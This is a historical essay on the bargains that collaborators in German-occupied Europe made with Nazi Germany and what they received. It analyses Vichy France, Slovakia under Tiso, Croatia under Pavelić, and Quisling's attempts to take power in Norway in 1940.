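# What collaborators in occupied Europe received from Nazi Germany in return

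## Who collaborated with Nazi Germany and what they wanted in return

Between 1939 and 1945 Nazi Germany conquered or dominated most of Europe. By the end of 1941 about 180 million non-Germans lived under some form of German occupation, according to an estimate Hirschfeld repeats in *Hitler's War Aims*. Germany could not run so large an area with only its own men, so it depended on governments, parties and individuals in the conquered countries to keep order, deliver food and weapons, send workers and, in many places, hand over Jews for deportation and murder. Most of those who helped expected something in return: a peace treaty, the return of prisoners of war, power at home, a state of their own, money or safety.

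"Collaboration", the usual name for helping Nazi Germany, comes from France. On 24 October 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain met Hitler at the railway station of Montoire. Pétain led the French government that historians call Vichy, after the town where it settled following France's defeat that summer. A few days after the meeting, he told the French by radio that he was embarking on a path of collaboration. In French the word still meant little more than cooperation, as *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, an essay on the wider historical debate, points out, and it took on the sense of treason later.

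A collaborator, in the broad sense, is anyone in an occupied or dependent country who knowingly helped the German authorities, for whatever motive. A collaborationist is a collaborator who shared Nazi aims and wanted a German victory. The online history encyclopedia EHNE traces the distinction to the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who in 1968 distinguished the "state collaboration" of governments from the "collaborationism" of believers. Some historians define collaboration more narrowly. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, counts only cooperation that was at least partly voluntary and went beyond seeking a way to live alongside the occupier. In Belgium, according to the Encyclopedie van de Vlaamse Beweging's *Collaboratie*, conduct that people had regarded as necessary adaptation in 1940 counted as collaboration by 1944.

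### Forms of German rule

Germany never adopted a single system for governing the territory it occupied. Hitler was indifferent to administration, and the arrangement in each country depended on strategy, racial doctrine, economic need and improvisation. Most of the occupied territory was governed in one of five ways.

The harshest form of German rule was annexation, which made a territory part of the German state. Germany annexed western Poland in 1939 and turned most of the land into new provinces, each called a Reichsgau. Himmler's officials then began expelling roughly a million Poles and Jews from these provinces, amid mass killings. Annexation left no national authority for Germany to bargain with.

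The Netherlands still formally existed as a country, but its queen and ministers had gone to London. Hitler appointed Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi, as Reichskommissar, the German civilian governor, who answered directly to Hitler. The Dutch civil service kept working under him.

The German army governed occupied Belgium and northern France through a military administration. General Alexander von Falkenhausen commanded it from Brussels, and Eggert Reeder headed its administrative staff. German planners at first saw military administrations as temporary, until the war was decided, but this one lasted for most of the occupation.

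Denmark was the only occupied country to keep its monarchy, parliament and national institutions, Kirshner reports in *Hitler's Collaborators*, citing the historian Philip Morgan's book of the same name. Its ministers continued to govern while German troops were in the country.

Slovakia, for example, was a dependent state. It had its own government and was formally Germany's ally, and German forces did not occupy it until late in the war. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe* groups it with Croatia, Hungary, Vichy France and others as countries allied to Germany or under heavy German influence.

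France was under several forms of occupation at once. According to EHNE's *Occupation regimes and logic*, Germany annexed Alsace and the Moselle in practice, though not by treaty, and closed off the departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais as a forbidden zone. A military administration controlled the rest of the occupied area, where Vichy's laws needed German approval, and Italy had its own zone.

How Germany ruled a country largely determined what collaborators there could sensibly ask for. Danish ministers still had a functioning state and could ask Germany not to interfere with it. A Dutch party leader had no state to protect, and anything he gained would reduce the Reichskommissar's powers.

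### The collaborators and what they asked for

Governments had the most to offer and usually asked for the most. According to *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, the leaders of twelve countries had to choose in 1940 between exile in London and some arrangement with Hitler. The leaders of nine went into exile. The king of Belgium stayed as a prisoner although his ministers went abroad, the Danish king and government accepted a German offer, and Pétain believed he could reach an agreement. Governments that cooperated wanted a respectable place in a German-dominated Europe, to keep their independence, or, for several states allied with Germany, better borders than the peace treaties after the First World War had given them.

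Vichy wanted to keep French territory whole and to use the defeat to remake France. It needed Germany's consent far more for the first aim than for the second. Robert Paxton, whose 1972 book on Vichy overturned the older view of the regime as a German imposition, told Dawsey in *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism* that in 1940 the Germans were obsessed with military security and booty and at first showed little interest in French internal affairs. Vichy therefore had room for its own programme, including laws that excluded Jews from public service and the professions, which Germany had not imposed. Germany gave up almost nothing by allowing Vichy this authority, but it would have had to concede much more in a peace settlement.

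The fascist parties wanted power. Vidkun Quisling in Norway, Anton Mussert in the Netherlands, Jacques Doriot and Marcel Déat in France and Léon Degrelle in French-speaking Belgium led movements that admired Hitler's Germany and expected to govern in its image. They also hoped for an equal and almost independent role in Europe after the war, which is why Hitler had little time for them, according to the Catholic Herald's review of Morgan's book. EHNE observes that Berlin also had little inclination to turn to extremists while a country's established politicians, officials and businessmen were willing to keep order and deliver goods.

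Separatist nationalists wanted their people to have their own state, or at least self-rule. Flemings in Belgium, Bretons in France and Ukrainians in Poland and the Soviet Union all had separatist movements, and some had taken German money before the war. A chapter on Belgium in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* records that Germany subsidised Flemish nationalist magazines and organisations under both the Weimar Republic and the Nazis. Separatists did not always set conditions for their support. On 3 June 1940 Staf De Clercq, leader of the Flemish nationalist party VNV, put his movement and what he said were its 30,000 male members entirely at the disposal of the new military administration. In November he said he had no doubt that whatever Hitler did would be good for the Flemish people. The VNV got posts for its members, but De Clercq had given up his main bargaining advantage by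 pledging the movement's support before agreeing on terms.

Individuals and firms mostly wanted smaller and more definite things. Firms wanted orders, officials wanted to keep or gain a post, informers wanted cash, and many workers wanted wages when the alternative was unemployment and hunger. To collaborators who joined the Waffen-SS, the fighting branch of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, usually offered some kind of racial equality in the Greater German Reich once Germany had won the war.

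Collaborators can also be sorted by belief. *Collaboration with the Third Reich* adopts the Swiss historian Werner Rings's four degrees of collaboration, which range from tactical cooperation by people who disliked Nazism to unconditional support. According to the essay, unconditional support never had the backing of more than two per cent of Europeans. The scale is useful for judging guilt, but knowing what someone asked for is more helpful for understanding a bargain, since a convinced Nazi and a cautious civil servant might both want the same ministry.

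The groups overlapped. The VNV was both fascist and separatist, and the Vichy government began with conservatives and soldiers but later took in Déat and other collaborationists. Lemmes warns against treating state collaboration and collaborationism as entirely separate, because each influenced the other.

### The German bodies that made offers

Collaborators dealt with several German authorities. Hitler had the final say on the future of any territory but seldom made a decision. The Foreign Ministry, under Joachim von Ribbentrop, dealt with governments through its envoys. The best known was Otto Abetz, its ambassador in Paris, who handled political questions in France while the army ran the occupation. The army wanted secure rear areas, supplies and quiet, and its military administrations could grant local offices and favours.

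The SS controlled the German police, planned the resettlement of eastern Europe and recruited foreign soldiers. The Nazi Party had its own access to Hitler through Martin Bormann, who ran its central office, and its members filled many of the civilian posts in occupied countries. From July 1941, Alfred Rosenberg, a party ideologue born in Estonia, headed a ministry for the occupied eastern territories.

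These bodies competed, and their plans for Europe sometimes differed. A plan from Rosenberg's office provided for Ukraine to become an independent state allied to Germany. Prosecutors read it into the Nuremberg record on 10 December 1945, and PHDN, a French history website, reproduces it. But in July 1941 Hitler told Rosenberg and others that Germany would never withdraw from the conquered east and that no Ukrainian must carry arms. A Ukrainian nationalist who had heard only Rosenberg's side would have badly misjudged Germany's intentions.

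### Breach, disappointed hope and nominal grant

To assess each bargain, we need to know what the collaborator asked for, what Germany promised, which German authority made the promise, and what Germany delivered. If the collaborator received less than he expected, Germany may have broken its promise, he may have hoped for something it never promised, or it may have granted him something in name only.

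A breach is Germany's failure to keep an explicit promise. Germany made such promises when it invaded Norway and Denmark on 9 April 1940. In its memorandum justifying the invasion, printed by the Nuremberg Trials Project as *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), the German government declared that it had no intention of infringing Norway's territorial integrity and political independence "now or in the future". Denmark received a similar assurance that morning, along with a promise not to interfere in its internal government, according to PHDN's Nuremberg transcript.

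Norway fought, and ten days later General Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, noted in his diary that Germany was recalling its envoy and that Norway was at war with it. Prosecutors also quoted the diary at Nuremberg. Hitler then appointed a Reichskommissar for the country. The memorandum's sentence about independence did not require Norway to refrain from resisting, though a defender of Germany could point out that the memorandum had asked the Norwegians not to resist.

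A disappointed hope is an expectation that Germany encouraged or tolerated but never committed to meeting. A nominal grant is a title, state or office that Germany formally gave but that carried little of the power its name implied. Quisling's appointment as minister president of Norway in February 1942 was a nominal grant, because the Reichskommissar remained above him.

It matters whether collaborators were denied something they had been promised or only something they had hoped for, because Germany often took care to promise nothing. *Martin Bormann’s Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler’s Headquarters* (1941) records Hitler explaining this policy to Rosenberg, Göring, Field Marshal Keitel and others on 16 July 1941, three and a half weeks after the invasion of the Soviet Union. A Vichy newspaper had annoyed him by calling the campaign Europe's war, which he took as a hint that other countries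 should share in the gains. He said Germany did not need to declare its aims, because it could do anything where its power reached and nothing where it did not. His listeners were to act as if Germany held only a mandate over the conquered land, present the Germans as liberators and prepare the permanent regime in secret.

Hitler added that in Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium "we said nothing about our aims". This was false of the April 1940 assurances, unless he thought that a pledge had nothing to do with aims, but it was a fair description of his usual practice. Hirschfeld finds that throughout the war he refused to commit himself to any political design for Europe, and the Times Higher Education review of Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* singles out his refusal to promise subject peoples any political redemption. Disappointed hopes were still not the result of an innocent misunderstanding,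 because Hitler was recommending that Germany give a false impression without making a promise it would then break.

Belgians quarrelled bitterly after the war over whether King Leopold III had been a collaborator at all, and De Jonghe (1978), in *Berchtesgaden (19 november 1940)*, declines to judge his conduct. In 1940 Leopold had his sister, the crown princess of Italy, obtain an invitation for him to Berchtesgaden, Hitler's mountain residence, where he pressed Hitler to publicly guarantee Belgium's independence after the war. Hitler refused, saying the enemy would take it for weakness. He also refused to free the French-speaking Belgian prisoners of war, gave a vague promise about food supplies, and made a remark about the survival of the dynasty.

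The conversation is recorded only in two separate accounts, a short Belgian one, which the king's secretary, Count Capelle, said he had written from what Leopold told him, and a fuller German one by Hitler's interpreter. Both record the request for a guarantee. Courtiers were cheerful afterwards and took Hitler's talk of a return visit as a good sign. On 26 November Capelle told Pierre Daye, a journalist and former senator, that the king had saved Belgium and brought back three guarantees: independence within some limits, the unity of the country and the continuation of the dynasty. De Jonghe wonders whether Capelle was mistaken or deliberately exaggerating. On 28 November Hitler issued an instruction on Belgium stating that he had made no promises about the country's future or the prisoners.

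## Slovakia from 1939 and Croatia from 1941: independence in name

Germany gave the Slovaks a state in March 1939, before the war began, and guaranteed its independence in a treaty signed that month. Leopold failed to get such a guarantee for Belgium from Hitler in November 1940. Germany sponsored a second state in Croatia in 1941. No other collaborators received as much on paper, and nationalists further east hoped to follow the Slovak model.

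### Hitler's offer to Tiso

Slovakia had been part of Czechoslovakia since 1918. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take Czechoslovakia's German-speaking borderlands, and the weakened government in Prague then conceded self-rule to the Slovaks. Hlinka's Slovak People's Party, a Catholic nationalist party, took complete power in Slovakia, and one of its leaders, the priest Jozef Tiso, became premier. In November, Germany and Italy awarded southern Slovakia to Hungary. Slovakia lost about a fifth of its land and a quarter of its population, according to Tönsmeyer's *Die Bedeutung der Slowakei für das Deutsche Reich in den Jahren 1939-1945* (1996).

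Some Slovak leaders already wanted more than self-rule. In the autumn of 1938 Ferdinand Ďurčanský, a minister in Tiso's government, told Hermann Göring that the Slovaks wanted full independence with the strongest possible ties to Germany and never wanted to belong to Hungary, according to German minutes that PHDN reproduces. He also promised to solve "the Jewish problem" much as Germany was doing. Göring favoured supporting the Slovaks because Czechoslovakia without Slovakia would be "still more at our mercy", according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's copy of the minutes, and because the German air force could use Slovak bases against the east.

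In March 1939, Prague dismissed Tiso and sent in troops to stop the country from breaking up. German emissaries pressed his successor, Karol Sidor, to declare independence. Sidor refused, so Hitler invited Tiso to Berlin.

Hitler met Tiso on 13 March and told him that he wanted nothing from Slovakia and had no interests east of the Carpathians. If the Slovaks wished to be independent, he would support them and "even guarantee it", but if they hesitated, he would leave them to events for which he was no longer responsible. They had only hours to decide. Ribbentrop then produced a message reporting Hungarian troop movements on the Slovak border, which Hitler read and mentioned to Tiso. In PHDN's transcript of the Nuremberg trial, the prosecutor also states that Ribbentrop gave Tiso a law proclaiming independence, already drafted in Slovak.

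*The Slovak State’s Establishment*, a leaflet from Slovakia's Nation's Memory Institute (ÚPN), records that Tiso refused to declare independence himself and insisted that only the Slovak parliament could do so. The parliament voted unanimously for independence the next day, and on 15 March German troops occupied the Czech lands.

The Hungarian threat was real enough to frighten Tiso. Germany had earlier offered Hungary Slovak territory in return for attacking Czechoslovakia, and Hungary had declined, as Janek recounts in *The History of the Slovak-Hungarian “Little War”* (2015). But on 10 March the Hungarian cabinet had resolved to occupy Subcarpathia, the easternmost province of Czechoslovakia, if Slovakia became independent. Independence, which Hitler recommended to Tiso as protection from Hungary, would therefore send the Hungarian army into Subcarpathia.

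### The Treaty of Protection and its first test

The treaty that followed has five short articles. Its German text, the *Vertrag über das Schutzverhältnis zwischen dem Deutschen Reich und dem Slowakischen Staat* (1939), is dated 18 March in Vienna and 23 March in Berlin. In Article 1, Germany undertook to protect Slovakia's political independence and territorial integrity.

In return, Article 2 allowed the German armed forces to build installations at any time in a strip of western Slovakia, from the border to the eastern edge of the Little Carpathians, the White Carpathians and the Javorník range, and to garrison them as strongly as they saw fit. Slovakia had to provide the land and let German supplies in duty-free, and Germany exercised military authority throughout the strip. Slovakia also agreed to organise its army in close agreement with the German armed forces (Article 3) and to conduct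 its foreign policy in close agreement with the German government (Article 4). Article 5 set the term at 25 years.

Tiso objected to Hitler that the military zone would amount to an occupation of Slovakia. According to later testimony by Tiso's colleague Vojtech Tuka, which Janek cites, Hitler replied that the zone had only strategic importance and would remain under Slovak administration.

Under a confidential economic protocol, any natural resources Slovakia did not need were to go "in first line" to Germany, and a German agency was to take over the survey of Slovakia's subsoil, according to the text in PHDN. Tönsmeyer adds that the protocol brought industry, finance and transport under German control, and that Ribbentrop would not have signed the treaty without it.

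Even so, the Slovaks kept much that the Czechs lost in the same week. Hitler's decree of 16 March, printed in *Das Protektorat über Böhmen und Mähren* (1939), made the Czech lands a protectorate inside the German Reich. Germany ran their foreign affairs and customs, and a Reich Protector could block their laws and dismiss their ministers by withdrawing his confirmation. Slovakia had its own parliament, foreign ministry and army. Tiso declared, "We are not a protectorate; we are free and independent," according to *German Protection* (1939), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post.

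The paper printed his words on 23 March. At half past five that morning Hungarian troops had crossed into eastern Slovakia from Subcarpathia.

Hungarian troops advanced about twenty kilometres in two days. The Slovak army had just lost its Czech officers and was short of shells, partly because German troops had taken over the depots in the new military zone, which held most of the artillery and anti-aircraft ammunition. When Hungarian bombers attacked the airfield at Spišská Nová Ves, the anti-aircraft guns there had no ammunition. Germany arranged a ceasefire on 24 March, but it refused to back Slovak claims in the negotiations and told the Slovaks that trying to restore the old border would be futile. Hungary kept 1,056 square kilometres, with 74 villages and about 40,000 people.

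This breached the plain wording of Article 1. Germany had undertaken to protect the integrity of Slovak territory, and within two weeks it was advising the Slovaks to accept the loss of some. Germany did have a partial defence, since no treaty had ever fixed the border between Slovakia and Subcarpathia. The Hungarian foreign minister, István Csáky, also privately gave German protests as one reason for halting the advance, so the guarantee may have saved Slovakia from losing more. Tönsmeyer also notes that Germany had reserved its freedom to decide what to do if Hungary or Poland attacked. No such reservation appears in the published treaty, and it would have left Germany free not to act in the two cases in which Slovakia was most likely to need protection.

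### Salzburg and the uses of a guarantee

For the first year, German diplomats had a reason to treat Slovakia well. They wanted it to show Hungary, Romania and their neighbours that a country could accept German patronage and keep its sovereignty. Hans Bernard, the German envoy in Bratislava, called it a "visiting card". Slovakia also joined the attack on Poland in September 1939, and Germany rewarded it with border districts that Poland had taken from Czechoslovakia. On 21 October Hitler told the Slovak envoy that Slovakia's conduct had established the Slovak state for good. Until then, according to Tönsmeyer, German officials had still been circulating plans to partition it.

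After defeating France, Germany no longer needed a visiting card, and in June 1940 Bernard wrote that it was time to withdraw it and make clear that only German wishes counted in Slovakia. Ďurčanský, by then both interior and foreign minister, had been pursuing a more independent foreign policy. On 28 July Ribbentrop received Tiso, now president, at Salzburg and told him to dismiss Ďurčanský, give the foreign ministry to Tuka and make Alexander Mach interior minister. Tuka and Mach led the party's pro-German radicals. According to ÚPN's *Salzburg Conference*, Tiso resisted until Ribbentrop threatened him with Hitler's intervention. He made the changes the next day.

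Ribbentrop's side accused the Slovaks of failing to keep their part of the treaty and argued that Germany, as guarantor of Slovakia's independence, could not tolerate internal decay that endangered it. Germany was thus using a clause that Tiso had accepted as protection from Hungary to justify choosing his ministers.

Germany then sent advisers into almost every branch of the Slovak government. Tuka routinely asked Ribbentrop, through the German legation, about even trivial decisions and waited for the answer. Yet Salzburg did not end Slovak self-government. Bormann's party office had wanted something close to a protectorate, and German businessmen had wanted a customs and currency union. The Foreign Ministry defeated both ideas, partly to protect its own jurisdiction. ÚPN finds that Tiso's moderates regained the upper hand over the radicals from 1941 because Germany wanted a quiet country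 behind its front against the Soviet Union.

### The deportation agreement of 1942

Tiso's government adopted antisemitic policies before Germany pressed it to do so. Within weeks of independence, it had defined who was a Jew and barred Jews from several professions. After Salzburg, the SS officer Dieter Wisliceny arrived as adviser on Jewish affairs and pushed the government further, towards a racial code that it adopted in September 1941.

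In 1942 the German and Slovak governments agreed to deport Jews from Slovakia. Tuka, who handled the talks in a small and secretive circle, agreed that Slovakia would pay 500 Reichsmarks for each Jew Germany took. In a note that appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Expenses for Food, Clothing, and Housing for Jews from Slovakia*, the German legation said the fee covered lodging, food, clothing and retraining, since few of those arriving were fit for work. In return, according to a cable from Berlin of 2 May printed in Jewish Virtual Library's *Purging Slovakia of Jews*, Germany undertook to keep the deported Jews in the east permanently, give them no chance of returning, and make no claim on their property in Slovakia beyond the fee.

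Germany kept this promise by murdering the deportees. Between March and October 1942 the Slovak authorities deported about 58,000 people, of whom only a handful survived. Their property stayed in Slovakia, where the state and its clients had already been taking over Jewish businesses. At 500 Reichsmarks a head, Slovakia's bill would have been nearly 29 million. Slovakia's Jewish community, which later went to court in Berlin to reclaim the money, told the Jewish news agency JTA that state records show Slovakia paid only part of it.

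The transports stopped that autumn. Several ministers, the churches and the Vatican had objected, and Slovak soldiers had brought home reports of what was happening to Jews in the east. Tönsmeyer cautions that the pause also suited Himmler, who hoped to raise money by selling exit permits to rich Slovak Jews. The pause still lasted almost two years, until Slovakia could no longer decide whether to deport Jews.

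On 29 August 1944 part of the Slovak army and partisan groups rose against Tiso and the Germans. German troops moved in with Tiso's consent, disarmed Slovak divisions in the east and crushed the rising by the end of October. Tiso remained president, but the country was under German occupation, and the Germans now hunted the remaining Jews themselves. By the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's count, German and Slovak authorities deported more than 70,000 Jews from Slovakia in all, and the Germans murdered more than 60,000 of them.

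### Pavelić's Croatia

Croatia's independence was a by-product of a campaign Hitler had not planned. In March 1941 a coup in Belgrade overthrew the government that had just allied Yugoslavia with Germany, and on 6 April Germany invaded. German agents in Zagreb first approached Vladko Maček, leader of the Croatian Peasant Party and by far the most popular politician in the country. He declined to head a new state, so they turned to the Ustaše, a small fascist and separatist movement whose leader, Ante Pavelić, had spent years in exile in Italy. On 10 April, as German troops entered Zagreb, the Ustaša officer Slavko Kvaternik proclaimed the Independent State of Croatia on the radio. Pavelić arrived a few days later to rule it.

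Pavelić received far more land than Tiso. The new Croatian state included all of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which Croatian nationalists had long claimed. It had over six million people, nearly two million of them Serbs.

Pavelić had depended on Mussolini's support and had promised him Dalmatia, the Adriatic coast, in exchange. In the Rome treaties of 18 May 1941 he ceded much of it, including Split, Šibenik and most of the islands. He also agreed to have no navy, to keep a broad strip behind the coast free of Croatian military installations, and to accept as king an Italian duke who never came to take the throne. In return, Italy guaranteed Croatia's independence and territory. Hitler had never offered Pavelić Dalmatia and was content to let Italy have it. But many Croats never forgave their nationalist government for beginning its rule by giving up the most famous part of the national territory.

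A line running from north-west to south-east divided what remained, with German troops to the north and Italian troops to the south. Within months, the Ustaše's massacres of Serbs had driven many of the survivors into revolt. The Italians responded by moving back into the coastal strip and taking over much of its civil administration. They sometimes sheltered Serbs and Jews from Pavelić's men, and they armed Serb bands to fight the communist-led Partisans. North of the line, Germany had secured priority access to Croatian minerals and made the government help pay for the upkeep of German troops.

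When Italy surrendered in September 1943, Pavelić declared the Rome treaties void and claimed Dalmatia back, with Hitler's approval, but he gained control of little of it. German troops occupied the coast and fought the Partisans for it. Germany also put Istria and Rijeka under German administration and kept Croatian officials out of Zadar. Italy's surrender also deprived Pavelić of the only other power he could play off against Germany.

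### What the two governments controlled

| | Slovakia | Croatia |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Own police and party militia; German advisers from 1940; German security police in charge of repression from August 1944 | Own police and Ustaša militia, though not in much of the Italian zone or in Partisan areas; a rival police force under Himmler's representative from 1943 |
| Property | Seized Jewish firms and homes; German companies came to dominate heavy industry | Seized Serb and Jewish property; Germany had first call on minerals |
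| Schools and religion | Government ran schools in a Catholic and nationalist spirit | Government banned the Cyrillic script and pressed Orthodox Serbs to become Catholics |
| Persecution | Own anti-Jewish laws; carried out the 1942 deportations; no control after August 1944 | Own camps and massacres; handed Jews over to Germany in 1942 and 1943 |
| Army | Own army, tied to Germany by treaty | Own army, increasingly under German command |
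| Borders | Never recovered the land lost to Hungary in 1938 and 1939 | Gained Bosnia and Herzegovina, lost most of Dalmatia until 1943 and regained it largely on paper |

The Slovak and Croatian governments both got much of what they had wanted. Tiso's party ran a Slovak state with Slovak officials and schools for more than five years, most of that time without German troops outside the western zone, while the Czechs next door lived under a Reich Protector. War orders brought an unusually strong boom in 1942 and 1943. Hitler had told Tiso that the alternative was to face Hungary alone, and a Slovak nationalist could reasonably prefer almost anything to that. Považan (2014), in *Slovakia 1939*, counts the country as a state in fact, whatever its legal standing. The Ustaše, who could never have won an election, received a country and a free hand to destroy the minorities in it. By most estimates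 they killed about 300,000 Serbs or more, and they or the Germans killed most of the country's Jews and Roma. When Pavelić visited Hitler in June 1941, Hitler advised him to pursue a nationally intolerant policy for fifty years.

In this case, though, Germany gave up almost nothing by granting what is on the list. It had no interest in Slovak schools, and it already wanted Jews persecuted. When Slovak wishes conflicted with German interests, the Slovaks lost. Their politicians sent troops against the Soviet Union in 1941 hoping to regain the south from Hungary, but the Slovak state never recovered it. The German high command had at first tried to limit its allies' contributions to keep its freedom of action in the peace settlement.

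The two sides' economic interests also conflicted. Under an agreement of January 1940, Germany gained control over production in 25 of the most important Slovak arms firms. Nižňanský and Tulkisová describe in *Preparing and Signing of the Slovak-German Agreement on Defence Economy* (2006) how the Slovaks had tried to drag out the talks. The German share of the capital in Slovak companies rose from 4 per cent in 1938 to almost 52 per cent in 1942. Germany also bought Slovak goods on account and let the debt mount without interest, so Slovakia was in effect lending it money for the war. By July 1944 Germany owed about 6.7 billion crowns, twice what the Slovak state spent.

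Before August 1944, therefore, Tiso's government decided a good deal, including the fate of most Slovak Jews, and its leaders cannot pass that responsibility to Berlin. "Independence in name" is a little too harsh if it means that they decided nothing. But they had no means of holding Germany to the arrangement. Tönsmeyer judges them badly advised even by their own standards, because the SS had plans, in the event of victory, to Germanise some of the Slovaks, deport or exterminate others and settle their land with colonists. Hitler might never have adopted those plans, and the Foreign Ministry had fought off milder ones in 1940. But the treaty would not have stopped him, since after a victory he would no longer have needed Slovakia's army, its factories or its value as a showcase.

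## April 1940: Quisling's coup in Norway and Germany's bargain with Denmark

Vidkun Quisling came to Berlin in December 1939 looking for help to take power in Norway. Unlike the governing party Germany dealt with in Slovakia, his party had never won a seat in parliament. Quisling was a former general staff officer who had served as defence minister from 1931 to 1933 and then founded and led the fascist party Nasjonal Samling ("National Unity"). It took 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1933 and 1.8 per cent in 1936, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Vidkun Quisling*. *Der Prozess gegen Vidkun Quisling* (Henningsen, 2026) puts its membership on the eve of the occupation at about 2,000.

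### What Quisling offered Hitler

Quisling had two useful contacts in Berlin. Alfred Rosenberg, who then ran the Nazi Party's foreign affairs office, liked his talk of a union of Nordic peoples. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wanted bases on the Norwegian coast and had already raised the idea with Hitler in October 1939.

On 11 December Quisling told Raeder that the Norwegian government had a secret agreement to let British troops land near Stavanger. There was no such agreement. Quisling said his party wished to offer bases to the German armed forces to forestall the British. The Storting, Norway's parliament, had recently extended its own term by a year, and Quisling argued that from January neither it nor the government would be legal. Raeder (1939), in *Report of the Commander in Chief of the Navy to the Führer*, told Hitler the next day that if this led to an upheaval, Quisling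 was prepared to take over the government and ask Germany for aid. Raeder thought Quisling reliable but advised caution, because one could never know how far people making such offers were merely pursuing their own party's schemes.

*Preliminary Report on Germany's Crimes Against Norway* (Palmstrøm and Torgersen, 1945) reproduces a more detailed plan that Rosenberg wrote down. Selected Norwegians would train in Germany, return with experienced Nazi fighters and seize key points in Oslo. The new government would then call in a German fleet waiting near the entrance to Oslo with troops aboard. Quisling expected the king to accept the result. He claimed 15,000 party members and 200,000 to 300,000 followers. Rosenberg added, falsely, that the party had not stood in parliamentary elections, which concealed how badly it had done in them.

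Hitler met Quisling in mid-December. Raeder dated the conversation to the 14th, while Rosenberg's office recorded meetings on the 16th and 18th. According to the office's report, which prosecutors read out at Nuremberg (Mazal Library, 1945), Hitler said repeatedly that he would prefer Norway to stay neutral, but that he would have to act if the enemy tried to extend the war. He promised Quisling's movement financial support. Officials set this at 200,000 gold marks in January, and later at 10,000 pounds sterling a month for three months from 15 March. Quisling was also promised coal and sugar for Norway.

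That account contains no promise of office. As Raeder recalled it, straight after the meeting Hitler ordered the high command to prepare an operation against Norway, so Quisling had helped to bring about an invasion before he secured any terms for himself. It is harder to say how much his warnings mattered, since the navy had been pressing for Norwegian bases for two months. Hitler's planners then dropped the idea of a coup whose leaders would invite the Germans in. Early in April the Germans called Quisling to Copenhagen to give military information to a staff officer, but did not tell him the date of the attack.

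### Six days in April

Germany's plans for Quisling on the day of the invasion are unclear. Palmstrøm and Torgersen, writing for the Nuremberg prosecution, state that the troops were to arrest the government and make the king appoint a Quisling cabinet. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum also reports early plans that tentatively put him in charge. But at 4:30 a.m. on 9 April the German envoy, Curt Bräuer, took Berlin's demands to the existing government and handed over a memorandum offering it an assurance of independence. Henningsen judges that Quisling had no part in Hitler's strategic thinking. Bräuer's approach to the existing government makes it likely that Germany first hoped for an ordinary Norwegian government that would submit, as Denmark's did that morning.

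The Norwegian ministers rejected the demands. A Norwegian battery in the fjord below Oslo sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying troops meant for the capital. The delay gave King Haakon VII, the government and about a hundred members of the Storting time to leave by special train before half past seven. German soldiers took Oslo later that day but had no government there to deal with.

Quisling used the gap to announce on the radio at 7.30 that evening that the government of Johan Nygaardsvold had resigned and that he had taken over as prime minister and foreign minister, according to the hour-by-hour chronology *April 1940*. Two hours later he repeated the announcement and warned of serious consequences for anyone who refused to cooperate. Some of his ministers learned of their appointment from the radio or the newspapers. Five of the eight other men he named never took office, according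 to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1940*, and the cabinet never managed to meet.

Hitler decided to back Quisling anyway. On 10 April Bräuer met the king at Elverum, north of Oslo, and demanded that he appoint Quisling. Haakon told his ministers that he could not do so because neither the people nor the Storting had any confidence in Quisling, and that he would abdicate if they felt obliged to accept the demand. The ministers supported his refusal. The next day German aircraft bombed Elverum and then Nybergsund, the village where the king and ministers had taken refuge.

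Quisling had made a settlement harder to reach. On the evening of 9 April, shortly before the news of his broadcast, the Storting had agreed to negotiate with the Germans. Other German demands might have divided its members, but the king could refuse a prime minister whose party had no seats in parliament and have the country's support. There were other reasons for the refusal too. The government had already rejected Germany's terms once, before Quisling did anything, and on the first night the German air attaché drove north with paratroopers to try to capture the king.

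Quisling was of little use to the Germans in Oslo, where officials did not accept his authority and German commanders needed a working administration while fighting continued elsewhere. The Germans took control of the ministries and dismissed him on 14 April, though some accounts give the 15th. The Supreme Court, the only lawful state body left in the city, then appointed an Administrative Council for the occupied districts with German agreement. Quisling had understood Hitler's support on 9 April as a commitment, but Germany broke no recorded promise when it removed him less than a week later.

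### Terboven's search for a better partner

Bräuer had hoped the king would accept the council, but the king did not, and the fighting went on. On 24 April Hitler issued a decree putting the occupied parts of Norway under a Reichskommissar, Josef Terboven, until then the Nazi Party's regional leader in Essen. The decree gave Terboven supreme authority in civil affairs. He could govern through the Administrative Council and the Norwegian civil service, and Norwegian law was to stay in force where it was compatible with the occupation. The decree did not mention Quisling or his party.

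The king and his ministers left for Britain on 7 June, and the last Norwegian forces in the country capitulated soon afterwards. Terboven then tried to get the Storting's presiding officers who were still in Norway to help set up a "National Council" in place of the exiled ministers. On 17 June, under heavy German pressure, they declared that the authority the Storting had given the government at Elverum in April was invalid, according to the Storting's *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*. They also asked the king to accept the new arrangement and said they would otherwise tell the Storting to depose him, but Haakon refused again.

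Such a council would have had a far better claim to obedience than Quisling, and Terboven was willing to sacrifice him for it. In late June he made Quisling step aside as party leader and go to Berlin. Time reported in 1940 that Norwegians reacted with fury when Quisling came back after two months. By then Rosenberg and Raeder had spoken up for him, and Hitler had received him in August. On 7 September, according to the chronology *September 1940*, Hitler decided that both Terboven and Quisling should stay and that the talks should continue.

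Three days later the members of the Storting voted 75 to 55 in their party groups to suspend the king until there was peace. Archontology's *Norway* points out that the vote was only advisory, that a constitutional change needed a two-thirds majority, and that some twenty members from the north were absent. Even so, most of the elected members who voted had accepted much of what Germany wanted. The talks then broke down over Germany's remaining demands and had ended by 18 September.

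Terboven announced his own settlement on 25 September. He declared that the royal house would not return, and falsely claimed that two thirds of the Storting had repudiated it. He ended the Administrative Council and dissolved every party except Nasjonal Samling. He appointed thirteen ministers, nine of them members of Quisling's party. Six had been on Quisling's list in April, but Quisling was not a minister, and there was no prime minister.

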